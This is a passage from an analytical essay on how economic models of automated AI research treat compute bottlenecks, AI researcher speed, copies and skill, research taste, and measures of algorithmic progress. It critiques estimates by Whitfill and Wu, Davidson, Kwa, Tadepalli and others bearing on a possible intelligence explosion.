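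The table gives their estimates, with standard errors in brackets. In every row but the last, the standard errors come from simulations that allow for noise in the data.

| Data or method | σ with total research compute | σ with near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 2.58 (0.66) | −0.10 (0.42) |
| 2020 onwards only | 1.49 (0.63) | −0.77 (0.57) |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 (0.45) | −0.13 (0.42) |
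| DeepMind only | 2.30 (0.81) | −0.01 (0.42) |
| Compute prices calculated differently | 0.89 (0.12) | −0.13 (0.16) |
| Local wages as an instrument | 2.77 (0.31) | 0.13 (0.38) |

The instrument in the last row deals with a possible confounder. If researchers became better at using chips, their pay and their compute per head would both rise without any substitution. Whitfill and Wu therefore use only the part of the price change that follows local wages for skilled work.

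At face value, the main estimates of σ, 2.58 and −0.10, have very different implications. If labor rises a thousandfold while the other input stays fixed, a σ of 2.58 with equal weights on the two inputs multiplies research effort by about 330. A σ of zero, the nearest possible value to −0.10, leaves research effort unchanged.

Each estimate is less certain than the headline result implies. The authors describe the results as qualitatively similar in every check, but the 0.89 estimate is below 1, which makes the inputs mild complements, and it is the most precise figure in its column. The estimate from 2020 onwards is less than one standard error above 1. For near-frontier experiments, the usual 95 percent interval around the main estimate runs up to about 0.7, the same σ that Oberfield and Raval found in US manufacturing. At that value, compute would be a real constraint but not close to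 an absolute one.

### Why the same budgets give opposite answers

Both estimates start from the fact that these companies spent a growing share of their research money on compute. If the input is total research compute, it became much cheaper relative to staff as chip prices fell, and the companies shifted spending towards it, as they would if compute and staff were substitutes. If the input is near-frontier experiments, each one became more expensive relative to staff, because the largest training runs grew faster than chips became cheaper. The companies then spent a larger share on an input whose relative price had risen, as they would if the two were complements.

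To see how large the effect is, suppose the imagined laboratory employs the same 1,000 people in both years, uses no AI systems as researchers, and sees the price of chips halve relative to pay. As before, research compute grows threefold and the largest run grows fivefold.

| Input | Change in quantity per researcher | Change in price relative to pay | σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total research compute | × 3 | × 0.5 | 1.6 |
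| Near-frontier experiments | × 0.6 | × 2.5 | 0.56 |
| Experiments of fixed capability | × 9 | × 0.17 | 1.2 |

An economist studying this laboratory would get substitutes or complements from the same accounts, depending only on the definition.

The economist would do worse without seeing the research budget. Someone who assumed that research compute had kept pace with the largest training run, as Whitfill and Wu had to, would record a fivefold rise in research compute and no change in near-frontier experiments. The two estimates of σ would then be 2.3 and exactly 0, which is suspiciously close to what Whitfill and Wu found. The assumption widens the gap between the estimates when training runs grow faster than research compute, and narrows it when they grow more slowly. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024 about 90 percent of OpenAI's research and development compute went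 to experiments and 10 percent to final training runs. That is a nine-to-one ratio of research to training compute, whereas Whitfill and Wu use one to three, although part of the difference may come from what OpenAI counts as training. Using the wrong ratio would not bias the estimates if the true ratio stayed constant, but nobody outside the companies knows whether it did.

The near-zero estimate also conflicts with the growth in headcount. If researchers and near-frontier experiments were perfect complements, a laboratory would need a fixed number of researchers per experiment. The number of near-frontier experiments is constant in the data, so headcount should have been constant too. But according to the same paper's figures, headcounts at Anthropic and OpenAI grew two- to threefold a year between 2022 and 2024. The regression can fit this growth with a near-zero estimate only because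 it leaves the coefficient on training compute free, although the model requires it to equal 1 − σ.

The regression's close fit is weak evidence in its favor. It explains 98 percent of the variation, compared with 86 percent for the baseline, but research compute is defined as a third of training compute, so the same variable appears on both sides of the equation.

This also weakens an argument the authors make against their baseline. They argue that if total research compute were the right input, adding training compute to the equation should not change the coefficient on prices. But adding a variable that is almost the same as the one being explained will nearly always change that coefficient.

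Whitfill and Wu acknowledge most of this. They call research compute their coarsest variable and warn that the near-frontier estimate "could be badly wrong" if the ratio has changed. They also list as limitations the small number of companies, the unreliable pay data, the CES form and the treatment of all researchers as equally good, and they don't claim to know which version is right. Both were among the nine economists who wrote Cunningham and colleagues' 2026 paper, which calls the findings "inconclusive". It adds that nobody knows whether the need for experiment compute rises as training runs grow, the point on which the two versions differ.

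### Whether only near-frontier experiments count

Without usable estimates, the dispute is about how much researchers can learn from smaller experiments. Sceptics of a software-driven acceleration accept that better algorithms reduce the compute a given experiment needs, but argue that researchers learn little from experiments at the smaller scale of earlier models, because some techniques help only in large models.

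Henry Josephson's article for Epoch AI on the XLab study supports them. His team combined three techniques known to work at small scale in a scaled-down GPT-2 with 165 million parameters, and together they gave a gain equivalent to about 3.5 times the compute. He estimates that the transformer's gain is 10 to 50 times at large scale, and that techniques of this kind account for perhaps 99 percent of all algorithmic gains. But he notes that nearly all the examples his team could find were the transformer and its derivatives, so the 99 percent estimate depends largely on a single invention, whose gains at small scale are disputed.

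Josephson's other example can support either side. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model in 2.8 million chip-hours, while Meta used 31 million on better chips to train Llama 3.1. As Josephson says, most of the techniques behind this difference work best at scale, but DeepSeek put them to use while short of chips.

In the Forethought note, Davidson replies to the sceptics that researchers might learn to extrapolate from experiments that use ever smaller fractions of a laboratory's compute. He also argues that if near-frontier experiments were the bottleneck, algorithmic progress would have slowed over the past ten years, and it didn't. In that time, he says, the largest training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so the number of near-frontier experiments the world could run fell significantly.

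If the compute available from chips grew 3.3-fold a year and the compute used in training runs grew four- to fivefold, the number of possible near-frontier experiments would fall over ten years to between a seventh and a sixty-fourth of its starting level. The chip figure is recent, so this is only a rough guide to the whole decade. If research effort were proportional to the number of near-frontier experiments, it would have collapsed. Steady progress is strong evidence against that proportionality, and hence against a σ of zero with near-frontier experiments as the input.

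Milder versions of the bottleneck claim survive. Suppose that σ is 0.7, that labor and near-frontier experiments have equal weight today, and that research labor grew a hundredfold over the decade. The formula then gives a roughly 20-fold rise in research effort, even though near-frontier experiments became scarcer. Labor was the scarce input at the start, so adding people helped a great deal. If the bottleneck has only recently begun to bind, Davidson would find no slowdown in the record.

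His count also covers the whole world, while most experiments happen inside companies that don't share their results. A company whose own stock of chips grew as fast as the size of its training runs could still do as many of those runs at once as before. Whitfill and Wu assume something close to this, while Davidson assumes the reverse. No laboratory has published the figures needed to tell which assumption is right.

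Josephson gives the most serious reply, arguing that what counts as a small experiment has changed. A test on a few hundred of Nvidia's H100 chips is small next to the training of GPT-4 but enormous by the standards of a few years earlier, and tests of that size may be enough to identify the techniques that work at scale. On this account, progress held up because the experiments researchers could run kept growing in absolute size. If so, Davidson's reply rules out near-frontier experiments as the bottleneck but not total research compute, which stays fixed in a software-driven acceleration. To rule out total compute as well, he would need a period in which algorithms kept improving while compute stayed constant, and modern AI has had no such period.

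The decade is more encouraging for his other answer. Researchers can make up for larger training runs by raising x in the formula N = x × E / T. The imagined laboratory gets its 700 useful experiments back if its researchers learn as much from runs at 0.6 percent of the largest one as they used to at 1 percent. Offsetting ten years of actual growth would have required going from 1 percent to between 0.15 and 0.016 percent. If that happened, it was largely a substitution of cognitive labor for compute. Whitfill and Wu keep x fixed, which amounts to assuming that AI researchers will be no better than people at extrapolating from small runs. With a fixed stock of chips, the largest run eventually stops growing, and from then on every improvement in x would add useful experiments instead of only replacing those lost to larger runs.

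## Turning AI speed, copies and skill into research labor

The rule L = H + A × K / c counts every AI researcher as one person. But AI systems don't think at human speed or have ordinary human talent, so anyone modeling an automated laboratory has to decide how much labor to count for an AI researcher that thinks fifty times faster than a person or has better ideas than anyone the laboratory could hire. Forecasters mostly agree on how to count copies but disagree about speed and skill, and the choice about skill affects whether a fixed stock of chips still puts a ceiling on progress.

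### Copies and speed

Suppose one AI researcher needs c units of compute to think at human speed, and s times as much to think s times as fast. The laboratory can then run

n = A × K / (c × s)

copies. The imagined laboratory's 20,000 inference chips run either 2,000 AI researchers at human speed or 200 at ten times human speed. The total amount of thinking, n × s, is the same.

Greenblatt and Lifland's *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* considers a larger company, which has 10 million H100 chips and uses a fifth of them to run AI researchers. It assumes that an AI as good as the best human researchers, thinking 50 times faster than a person, takes about 10 chips. The company can then run 200,000 copies, which do as much thinking as 10 million people. The calculation ignores that AI systems use chips more efficiently when run slowly, so it somewhat understates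 the extra compute needed for speed.

The figure of 50 is only partly about speed. Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* multiplies four guesses: 3 for working around the clock, 5 for faster thinking, 2 for better coordination, and 2 for varying the compute used and handing easy work to a cheaper, faster model. It rounds the product, 60, down to 50. It also estimates 20,000 copies at the time of full automation, a tenth of the other figure.

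Speed matters, even though total thinking is the same, because one person who thinks ten times faster doesn't duplicate work as ten people in parallel would. Suppose the parallel penalty applies only to the number of copies, with an exponent p:

serial labor = s × n^p

Serial labor is how many times faster a team gets through its thinking than one person working alone. With p = 0.5, 10,000 copies at ten times human speed supply 10 × 10,000^0.5 = 1,000 units. 100,000 copies at human speed supply only about 316, although both teams do the same number of thinking hours.

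Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) shows how much this can matter. It asked five researchers at leading AI companies to imagine that 30 digital copies, each thinking 30 times faster, had replaced every employee, and it described this as a 900-fold increase in cognitive labor. With p = 0.5, the increase in serial labor is about 164-fold. If the company had used the same chips for 900 copies per employee at human speed, it would be 30-fold. (The researchers expected compute for experiments to be a bottleneck in any case.)

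Many models apply the penalty to total thinking instead of to copies. The two teams in the example then both count as 316, because speed matters only through the extra hours of thinking it adds. If the penalty falls only on copies, this method understates the serial labor of a team running at 50 times human speed by a factor of about seven, given an exponent of 0.5.

However, faster thinking shortens only part of a research project. If a project takes a month of thinking and a month of waiting for experiments, a researcher who thinks 50 times faster finishes it in slightly over half the time. The economist Phil Trammell (2026) points out in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that some computations in a training run must wait for earlier ones, and that more chips don't shorten this wait.

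The exponent p probably isn't constant either. Greenblatt and Lifland use 0.7 for a workforce growing from 800 to 4,000 and 0.3 for one growing from 4,000 to 200,000, so a fivefold and a fiftyfold increase each count as about a threefold increase. Trammell goes further and argues that only a limited number of researchers can do useful work at any given time. For example, a robot factory with today's tools will not double its productivity in ten minutes, no matter how many of today's engineers join it. In his model, research input is limited by whichever is scarcer, the researchers or the technology for dividing up and recombining their work.

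Trammell expects AI systems to be much easier to coordinate than people, since new copies start with the same knowledge and can share code and experiment logs. But their sameness is also a weakness, and he suggests that Einstein and Bohr together may have moved quantum mechanics forward faster than a hundred copies of Einstein would have. He proposes giving larger and larger groups of AI agents a fixed problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and measuring when additional agents stop helping. This seems a good way to estimate p, since its current values are mostly guesses.

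### What the whole bundle is worth

Greenblatt and Lifland combine speed, copies and skill in a thought experiment. They compare an ordinary AI company that has a year with one that has a week, the same total compute, a fifth of the staff, and no researcher better than the ordinary company's median. They guess that the ordinary company makes at least ten times as much progress. By symmetry, a company with 50 times the speed, 50 times the staff and only world-class researchers should progress at least ten times faster than the ordinary one. Their best guess is twenty times faster.

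With their exponent of 0.3, the automated company has 50 × 50^0.3, or about 160, times as much serial labor. If skill adds nothing, a twentyfold speed-up requires progress to rise by about 0.6 percent for each one percent increase in serial labor, on average over the whole range. If skill adds something, the required rise is smaller.

A sceptic can object that a company with balanced spending on chips and staff loses more from a cut in labor than it gains from an equal increase. One of Greenblatt and Lifland's replies is that companies can't balance their spending on speed in this way, because they can't hire an employee who thinks 50 times faster at any salary.

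That reply also limits what we can learn from budgets. On OpenAI's reported 2024 split of 41 percent for staff and 59 percent for research compute, one percent more staff is worth about 0.7 times as much as one percent more chips. But if p is 0.5, one percent more speed is worth twice as much as one percent more staff, or about 1.4 times as much as one percent more chips. The spending data don't directly measure the value of speed, because no laboratory could buy it until recently.

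### Skill as a larger head count

Better algorithms can let a laboratory run more copies of an AI researcher, run them faster or make them smarter, and the laboratory chooses the mix. Redwood Research's post suggests that a tenfold increase in effective compute could give 3 times the copies, 1.25 times the speed and about 1.2 standard deviations more skill, measured against the spread of ability within a human profession. The skill figure comes largely from exams, on which GPT-4 scored about one standard deviation above GPT-3.5 with perhaps 10 to 30 times the effective compute. The gap ranged from 0.5 standard deviations on the SAT to 1.4 on the verbal GRE. The post reports "huge error bars", and one of its alternative methods gives 2 to 6 standard deviations.

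None of this says how many ordinary researchers a better one is worth. Cunningham and colleagues use the simplest conversion:

N = K × C^γ

N is the number of effective AI researchers, K is inference compute and C is capability. They define C as e raised to the model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, so each additional point multiplies N by e^γ. Their range for γ is 0.15 to 0.3, so each point increases N by 16 to 35 percent.

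A 10-point gain multiplies N by e^1.5 to e^3, or 4.5 to 20. Without any new chips, the imagined laboratory's 2,000 AI researchers would do the work of 9,000 to 40,000 of the old ones. The effect on research effort is much smaller, because AI labor is only one input. The elasticity of research effort with respect to AI labor is roughly the share of the research budget spent on running AI researchers, which no laboratory has published. If that share were 10 percent, the 10-point gain would raise research effort by 16 to 35 percent.

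Cunningham and colleagues calculate that each point would have to raise research effort by about 15 percent for acceleration to sustain itself. By their formula, this would require the laboratory to spend half its research budget on running AI researchers if γ is 0.3, and nearly all of it if γ is 0.15. They also make a rougher estimate from a survey in which Anthropic's engineers reported a fourfold gain from using Claude. That works out to about 9 percent per point over the 16 points gained since February 2025, and they consider the fourfold figure very likely too high.

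The value of γ is only a rough estimate. It comes from dividing the results of two studies that used different tasks and different generations of models, and the underlying report dates from 2023, before coding agents existed. The formula also replaces the number of copies in the earlier rule with K, the number of chips, so it ignores the possibility that a more capable model needs more chips to run.

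The formula puts skill inside the labor term. If labor and experiment compute are complements, smarter AI researchers therefore help a laboratory sooner reach the limit that compute sets on its research output, but they don't raise that limit.

### Taste outside the production function

The forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027* treats skill differently. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), which the group published in December 2025, separates coding from research taste, the ability to choose research directions, pick experiments and learn from their results. Its research block has three steps, written here with E for experiment compute and X for experiment throughput, the rate at which a laboratory gets experiments done:

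1. Serial coding labor = (coding labor)^0.5
2. X = [α × (E^0.65)^ρ + (1 − α) × (serial coding labor)^ρ]^(1/ρ), with ρ about −0.155
3. R = taste × X

Coding labor in the first step combines people and AI systems working on many coding tasks. The exponent of 0.5 applies to all of it, so the model doesn't distinguish between making AI coders faster and adding more of them. The second step is the CES formula, with a σ of about 0.87 and diminishing returns to both compute and labor, so doubling compute raises the ceiling on X by 57 percent.

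In the third step, taste multiplies the CES result, so improving taste raises the ceiling in proportion. The table shows the effect of some changes with chips fixed and, for illustration, equal weights on the two inputs.

| Change | Experiment throughput (X) | Research effort (R) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 times the coding labor | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 1,000,000 times the coding labor | 13 | 13 |
| Unlimited coding labor | 88 | 88 |
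| Taste rises from the median researcher's to that of the best in a thousand | 1 | 3.7 |
| Unlimited coding labor and the better taste | 88 | 320 |

Matching the gain from the better taste would take about 370 times the coding labor. The ceiling of 88 is very uncertain. The group's 90 percent interval for the pace of progress with unlimited coding labor runs from 2 to 201 times the present pace.

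The 3.7 comes from the model's scale of human talent. The median researcher has a taste of 1, and the 99.9th percentile, 3.1 standard deviations higher, has 3.7. If each standard deviation multiplies taste by the same factor, that factor is about 1.53. As effective compute grows, AI taste rises on the same scale and can exceed the human range. AI systems replace the people they are better than, and the model averages taste across the resulting mix of people and AI systems. An AI with median taste would raise the laboratory's average by only about 12 percent, because the better half of the staff would stay.

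Progress can then accelerate with a fixed number of chips even after coding labor has stopped helping. Suppose X has reached its ceiling and taste grows as A^m, where m is the number of times taste doubles when effective compute doubles. Then research effort also grows as A^m, while the effort needed for each proportional gain grows as A^β. Progress accelerates if m is greater than β, and the group calls this acceleration a taste-only singularity. It happens in 38 percent of simulations that use the parameters of Eli Lifland, one of the model's builders.

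At Redwood Research's rate of 1.2 standard deviations per tenfold increase in effective compute, each tenfold increase would multiply taste by about 1.66, which makes m about 0.22. That is below the lowest β (0.3) in a simplified version of the model published by METR in February 2026. The comparison is rough, because Redwood Research's mix also puts some of the gain into copies and speed, and its measure of skill isn't taste. Still, it suggests that the acceleration depends on AI systems gaining taste faster than they gained exam skill.

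There are good reasons to doubt that taste belongs entirely outside the formula. Researchers acquire taste by seeing how experiments turn out, and that knowledge goes out of date as the frontier moves. If so, a laboratory short of experiments will also become short of taste, and some of the ceiling returns. Averaging taste over the staff also doesn't account for the few people who choose the direction for everyone else. Nobody knows whether the scale holds outside the human range, where a researcher nine standard deviations above the median would have 50 times the median taste. Even within the human range, the group's evidence for a constant factor per standard deviation includes a survey with just 12 respondents.

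Thomas Kwa's simplified version, METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), drops taste, replaces the CES with Cobb-Douglas, and doesn't count copies. In this model, automated tasks are never the bottleneck, so AI raises labor by letting people concentrate on the remaining tasks. Labor becomes H / (1 − f), where H is human labor and f is the automated share of tasks. This doubles labor at f = 0.5 and multiplies it by 100 at f = 0.99.

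According to Kwa, Lifland said the original kept ρ slightly below zero because under Cobb-Douglas, infinite compute with a fixed staff gives infinite progress, which Lifland considered implausible. Kwa doesn't find it so implausible, and adds that the choice hardly matters because the ratio of labor to compute changes only 10- to 100-fold during the period he models. His point is fair for a 10-fold change but weaker for a 100-fold change. With equal weights and fixed compute, 100 times the serial labor multiplies throughput by 6.7 at ρ = −0.155 and by 10 under Cobb-Douglas.

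His simulations also show that a laboratory can have less compute per worker and still be short of labor. If labor grows a hundredfold and compute tenfold, with exponents of 0.2 on labor and 0.7 on compute (both within his ranges), compute per worker falls to a tenth. But the added labor multiplies research output by 2.5, while the added compute multiplies it by 5.

### Inferring labor from Anthropic's code

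All these conversions predict the value of AI systems from what they can do. In a July 2026 note, Kwa instead starts from a laboratory's output. Anthropic had reported that its contributors merged 8 times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa asks how much this raised the research value that each researcher produces, which he calls researcher uplift.

If a researcher used to spend half the working time on code, and code and other work combine by Cobb-Douglas, eight times the code and no change in the rest gives an uplift of 8^0.5, or 2.83. To test other cases, Kwa uses a CES function with a σ that describes how easily coding can replace other research work (not the σ between labor and compute). With b for the share of time originally spent coding and g for the speed-up of coding per hour, a researcher who divides time sensibly gets an uplift of

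U = [b × g^(σ−1) + (1 − b)]^(1/(σ−1))

and code output rises by a factor of

M = g^σ / U^(σ−1)

The first two columns of results below use Kwa's setup with b = 0.5 and M = 8. The last two show how the answer changes with other starting points.

| σ between coding and other work | Coding speed-up needed for 8 times the code | Uplift, given 8 times the code | Uplift, given 64 times the code | Uplift, given an 8-fold coding speed-up |
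|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23 | 2.75 | 3.8 | 2.2 |
| 1 | 8 | 2.83 | 8 | 2.8 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 2.91 | 17 | 4.5 |

When code output is eight times higher, the uplift hardly depends on σ, the elasticity of substitution between coding and other work, because two effects cancel. If the two kinds of work are complements, extra code adds little to research output, but researchers would also move time away from coding. Code output could then rise eightfold only if AI sped up coding enormously, which frees a lot of time for other work. If they are substitutes, extra code adds a lot, but researchers spend most of their time coding, so a modest speed-up is enough to explain the eightfold rise.

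The cancellation is nearly exact by luck. To a first approximation, the effect of σ on uplift is proportional to (ln M)²/2 − ln M, which is zero when M is e², or about 7.4. If Anthropic's code output grew to 64 times its old level, the same method would give an uplift anywhere from 3.8 to 17. The coding speedup is also a poor guide, as the last column shows, because it leaves out how people reallocate their time.

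Kwa concludes from the same data that σ is at least 0.5. If coding and other work were perfect complements, code output could at most double. At σ = 0.3, AI would have to speed up coding 114-fold, and researchers would spend only 3.5 percent of their time on it, a share he considers implausibly low.

Eight times as much code may not mean eight times as much useful code. In an earlier METR trial, developers allowed to use AI wrote about 1.8 times as many lines for a comparable issue, with a wide margin of error. Correcting for this, and assuming that AI helps less with code where mistakes have serious consequences, lowers Kwa's uplift estimate to between 1.8 and 2.1. Researchers may also be writing code they would not have bothered to write by hand, or writing it because it is fun. Kwa settles on an uplift of about 2.5, and notes that others at METR disagree with his assumptions and conclusion.

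AI uplift for researchers speeds up the whole lab by a smaller factor, because the lab's compute hasn't changed. Kwa uses Greenblatt's suggestion that progress is proportional to serial labor to the power 0.55. An uplift of 2.83 then speeds up research 1.77 times, and doubling the pace would take an uplift of 3.5. This would reconcile Kwa's figure with Anthropic's statement in April 2026 that its speedup from AI was "well short of" a sustained doubling.

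### A thousand freshmen and Alec Radford

Counting skill as extra people means that enough weak researchers can replace any strong one. Tadepalli finds it implausible that, as the standard model implies, some number of first-year computer science students would together do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) makes the same point about mediocre researchers and a genius, and gives it as one reason estimates based on the effective number of researchers could be wrong.

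Whether extra copies can make up for lower skill depends on the formula. Under N = K × C^γ, some number of copies of a weak model always equals one copy of any stronger model. In the AI Futures Model, this works only up to a point. With equal weights, no amount of extra coding labor can make up for taste that is more than 88 times better.

Tadepalli instead divides research into tasks, some of which AI systems can't do, so extra copies don't help with them. Within a task that AI can do, he still treats quality and cost as interchangeable, so an AI that does the task outstandingly well counts the same as one that does it adequately for less. He concedes that his criticism of the standard model applies here too, but calls the assumption "more palatable" for a single task than for AI research as a whole.

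This defence works well for tasks whose answers are easy to check. If a weak model writes a correct data-processing script one time in ten and an automatic test catches the failures, ten or twenty attempts are nearly as good as one attempt by an expert. The defence works badly when checking an answer requires an experiment. Suppose one in a thousand of a freshman's ideas for a new training method is good, and one in ten of Radford's. A hundred freshmen with one idea each are about as likely to have a good one as Radford is with a single idea, but the laboratory has to run a hundred experiments instead of one to find it. This is merely wasteful when the laboratory has plenty of chips, but when its stock is fixed, the extra experiments use up an input it can't replace. A model that adds freshmen to the labor supply at a fixed exchange rate therefore overstates their value most when labor is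 cheap.

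## What the function should measure as output

Most models use algorithmic efficiency (A) as the output, but forecasters can choose from at least six measures of progress. These measures grow at very different rates, and some can grow even when researchers discover nothing.

### Six measures of progress

To measure algorithmic efficiency, researchers usually pick a score, such as a given accuracy at predicting text, and track how much training compute it takes to reach it. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) cites an early finding that the compute needed to match AlexNet fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019, or about 1.7-fold a year. For language models, Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that pretraining efficiency had improved about threefold a year. In principle, this measure separates the effect of better algorithms from that of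 more compute. It misses abilities that no earlier model had at any level of compute, and most estimates cover only pretraining. Gundlach and colleagues, for instance, leave out the move to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, although they cite an estimate that the gain was equivalent to a tenfold increase in pretraining compute.

The rule L = H + A × K / c needs a different quantity, the inference compute saved on a fixed task, because that determines how many AI researchers a chip can run. Companies don't publish it, so Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, inferred it from prices between April 2024 and November 2025. The price of reaching a given benchmark score fell five- to tenfold a year. To isolate the part due to algorithms, they looked at open-weight models, which have thin profit margins because any company can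 host them, and divided out the falling cost of hardware. The remaining decline was about threefold a year.

The threefold figure depends heavily on which models are in the sample. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the estimate is 3.2-fold for the 35 price observations that were the best value at the time. For all 72 observations of open-weight models it is 0.85, which would mean efficiency got slightly worse. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that many developers optimize for other goals, such as speed. They also find that the cost of running the best available model rose 3- to 18-fold a year, so a laboratory that always uses its newest model for research won't get three times as many copies each year from the same chips.

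If A triples and training compute grows four- to fivefold each year, effective compute (A × T) grows 12- to 15-fold a year. Effective compute is a good guide to how capable the next model will be, but a poor measure of what researchers produce, because more than half of its logarithmic growth comes from buying chips.

METR's time horizon is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Tadepalli reports that it doubled every 196 days between 2019 and 2025 and every 131 days from 2023, or 3.6-fold and 6.9-fold a year. The time horizon reflects every stage of training, and hours of work are easier to interpret than benchmark scores. But the tasks are automatically scored and clearly scoped, and they average only 3.2 out of 16 on METR's own messiness scale. No task with a measured human time takes longer than 18.5 hours, so the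 suite is of little use for measuring models that handle longer work. More training compute also lengthens the horizon, and Tadepalli attributes only 46 percent of the growth to software.

The Epoch Capabilities Index is broader than the time horizon because it combines many benchmarks. But the 16-point gain from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4.8, in less than a year and a half, doesn't account for what the models cost to run. In Gundlach and colleagues' price data, about half of the measured progress on GPQA Diamond coincided with higher spending per run. The size of a point is also arbitrary, so a model with 150 points isn't 50 percent better than one with 100.

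Counts of ideas or papers are closest to what economists originally meant by the output of research, but ideas differ enormously in value. In Gundlach and colleagues' reconstruction of progress up to 2023, the transformer accounts for 72 percent of the gain, measured in logarithms, while most other inventions improved efficiency by less than 1.5-fold. The improvements they tested would have given a 21.7-fold gain together if their separate gains multiplied, but they gave only 7.9-fold. A growth rate for ideas would therefore depend mostly on who compiled the list. The closest thing to a count of ideas that a laboratory publishes is Anthropic's count of merged code, which rose much faster than Kwa's estimate of the research value behind it.

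### How far the efficiency estimates disagree

Even people who agree to measure efficiency disagree about how fast it grows. The table gives estimates of the yearly gain with 95 percent intervals, except for inference, which has a 90 percent interval.

| What the estimate covers | Gain per year | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining, only the gains that don't depend on scale | 1.09-fold | None given |
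| Pretraining, small scale | 1.5-fold | None given |
| Image recognition | 2.5-fold | 1.4 to 8 |
| Pretraining, all scales (Ho and colleagues) | 2.7- to 3-fold | 1.8 to 6.3 |
| Inference, fixed score on GPQA Diamond | 3.2-fold | 1.5 to 6.8 |
| All stages of training, from time horizons | 3.5-fold | 1.9 to 37 |
| All stages of training, Ho's 2026 estimate | 10-fold | None given |

The estimates differ partly because they include different things. The highest ones count post-training, the further training that turns a text predictor into a useful assistant or agent. Much of the recent progress has probably come from post-training.

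The estimate of algorithmic progress also depends on the method. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, compared models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, where the algorithms stay the same, and found that one percent more training compute lengthens the time horizon by about 0.45 percent. Dividing the horizon's growth rate by 0.45 gives the growth rate of effective compute, and subtracting the growth rate of training compute leaves the part due to algorithms, which is 3.5-fold a year. But if the time horizon doubles every 131 days and training compute still grows 4.5-fold a year, the same calculation gives about 16-fold. The result depends too much on the choice of period to show whether 3-fold or 10-fold a year is nearer the truth.

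This disagreement matters because, in Tadepalli's simulations, knowing the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45 percent of the uncertainty about whether a self-sustaining acceleration occurs, more than knowing all his other inputs together. Acceleration occurs in none of the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress and in 85 percent of the fifth with the fastest. Half the weight in his central estimate is on the 3.2-fold figure from prices, which would be 0.85 in the wider sample.

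### Progress that depends on scale

All these estimates treat A as a single number at any given time. Gundlach and colleagues tested this by training small transformers and LSTMs, the networks that many language models used before the transformer. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach an easy performance target, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Extrapolating to 2017 training budgets gives 77 times. At 2023 budgets the figure is 352 times, even for a transformer trained with early, rather inefficient recipes. The transformer is therefore worth more to a laboratory with more compute, which makes this kind of progress scale-biased. By contrast, the smaller improvements to transformers since 2017 helped about equally at every scale they tested.

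Gundlach and colleagues add up all the improvements between 2012 and 2023, including estimates from other work, and find a 76-fold gain for small training runs. For the largest runs, they can account for a 3,360-fold gain. Ho and colleagues estimated a 22,000-fold gain over the same period. Spread over eleven years, the 76-fold gain is about 1.5-fold a year, matching the rate Cunningham and colleagues cite for small runs. The 2.5-fold a year they cite for the largest runs matches Ho and colleagues' estimate, while Gundlach and colleagues' 3,360-fold gain is about 2.1-fold a year.

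The frontier figure is extrapolated from models with at most 29 million parameters, and it is sensitive to how well the LSTMs were tuned. An earlier version of the paper gave 6,930-fold, which Tadepalli still uses. The general pattern is more reliable than any of the totals.

Scale bias means that measured progress depends on the algorithm used for comparison. Suppose a laboratory stops inventing new algorithms and trains the same kind of transformer with 4.1 times as much compute each year. Its algorithms appear to improve 63 percent a year when compared with LSTMs, because the transformer's advantage grows with scale, but they don't improve at all when compared with an ordinary transformer. A forecaster who uses the first figure credits researchers with gains that came from compute, and so overestimates what more researchers could do with the same compute.

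An extreme example from Cunningham and colleagues shows what this could mean when compute is fixed. The usual formula makes capability equal to A × T, in suitable units. They propose min(A, T) × T instead, so that better algorithms (A) help only while there is enough training compute (T) to use them. Suppose A and T both start at 1. If both rise tenfold, capability rises to 100 under either formula. If only A rises tenfold, capability rises to 10 under the usual formula but stays at 1 under theirs. Training compute has, roughly, grown at least as fast as algorithms have improved, so the two formulas give the same history. They differ only when labor becomes abundant and compute stops growing, the case that matters for an intelligence explosion.

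Cunningham and colleagues also give the best reply, which is that laboratories may have found algorithms that work best at large scale because they expected to keep scaling. With a fixed stock of chips, they would have a reason to look for algorithms that make better use of small runs. The time needed to train a model to GPT-2's level fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year. Runs of that scale are now tiny, so this is some evidence that people can make small runs much more efficient when they try. But the figure measures training time rather than compute, and some of the gain may come from using chips better rather than from needing fewer calculations.

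### Why the units cancel

Tadepalli points out that the level of technology "has no natural units". Nothing in the data determines whether to call an improvement a doubling of A or a quadrupling of A².

Suppose that A and research effort both triple every year. The return to research (r), the number of times A doubles when cumulative research effort doubles, is 1. Suppose also that one percent more A gives one percent more research labor, because the same chips run more AI researchers. If an economist instead measures progress by B = A², B grows ninefold a year.

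| | Progress measured by A | Progress measured by A² |
|---|---|---|
| Growth per year | 3-fold | 9-fold |
| Return to research | 1 | 2 |
| Increase in research labor from one percent more progress | 1 percent | 0.5 percent |
| Product of the last two rows | 1 | 1 |

Measuring output as A² instead of A doubles the return to research and halves the response of labor, because a one percent rise in A² is only a half percent rise in A. Both columns describe the same laboratory, and the product of the return and the response is the same in each. When AI supplies all the labor and labor is the only input, progress speeds up if that product is above 1, so the choice of units doesn't affect whether it speeds up.

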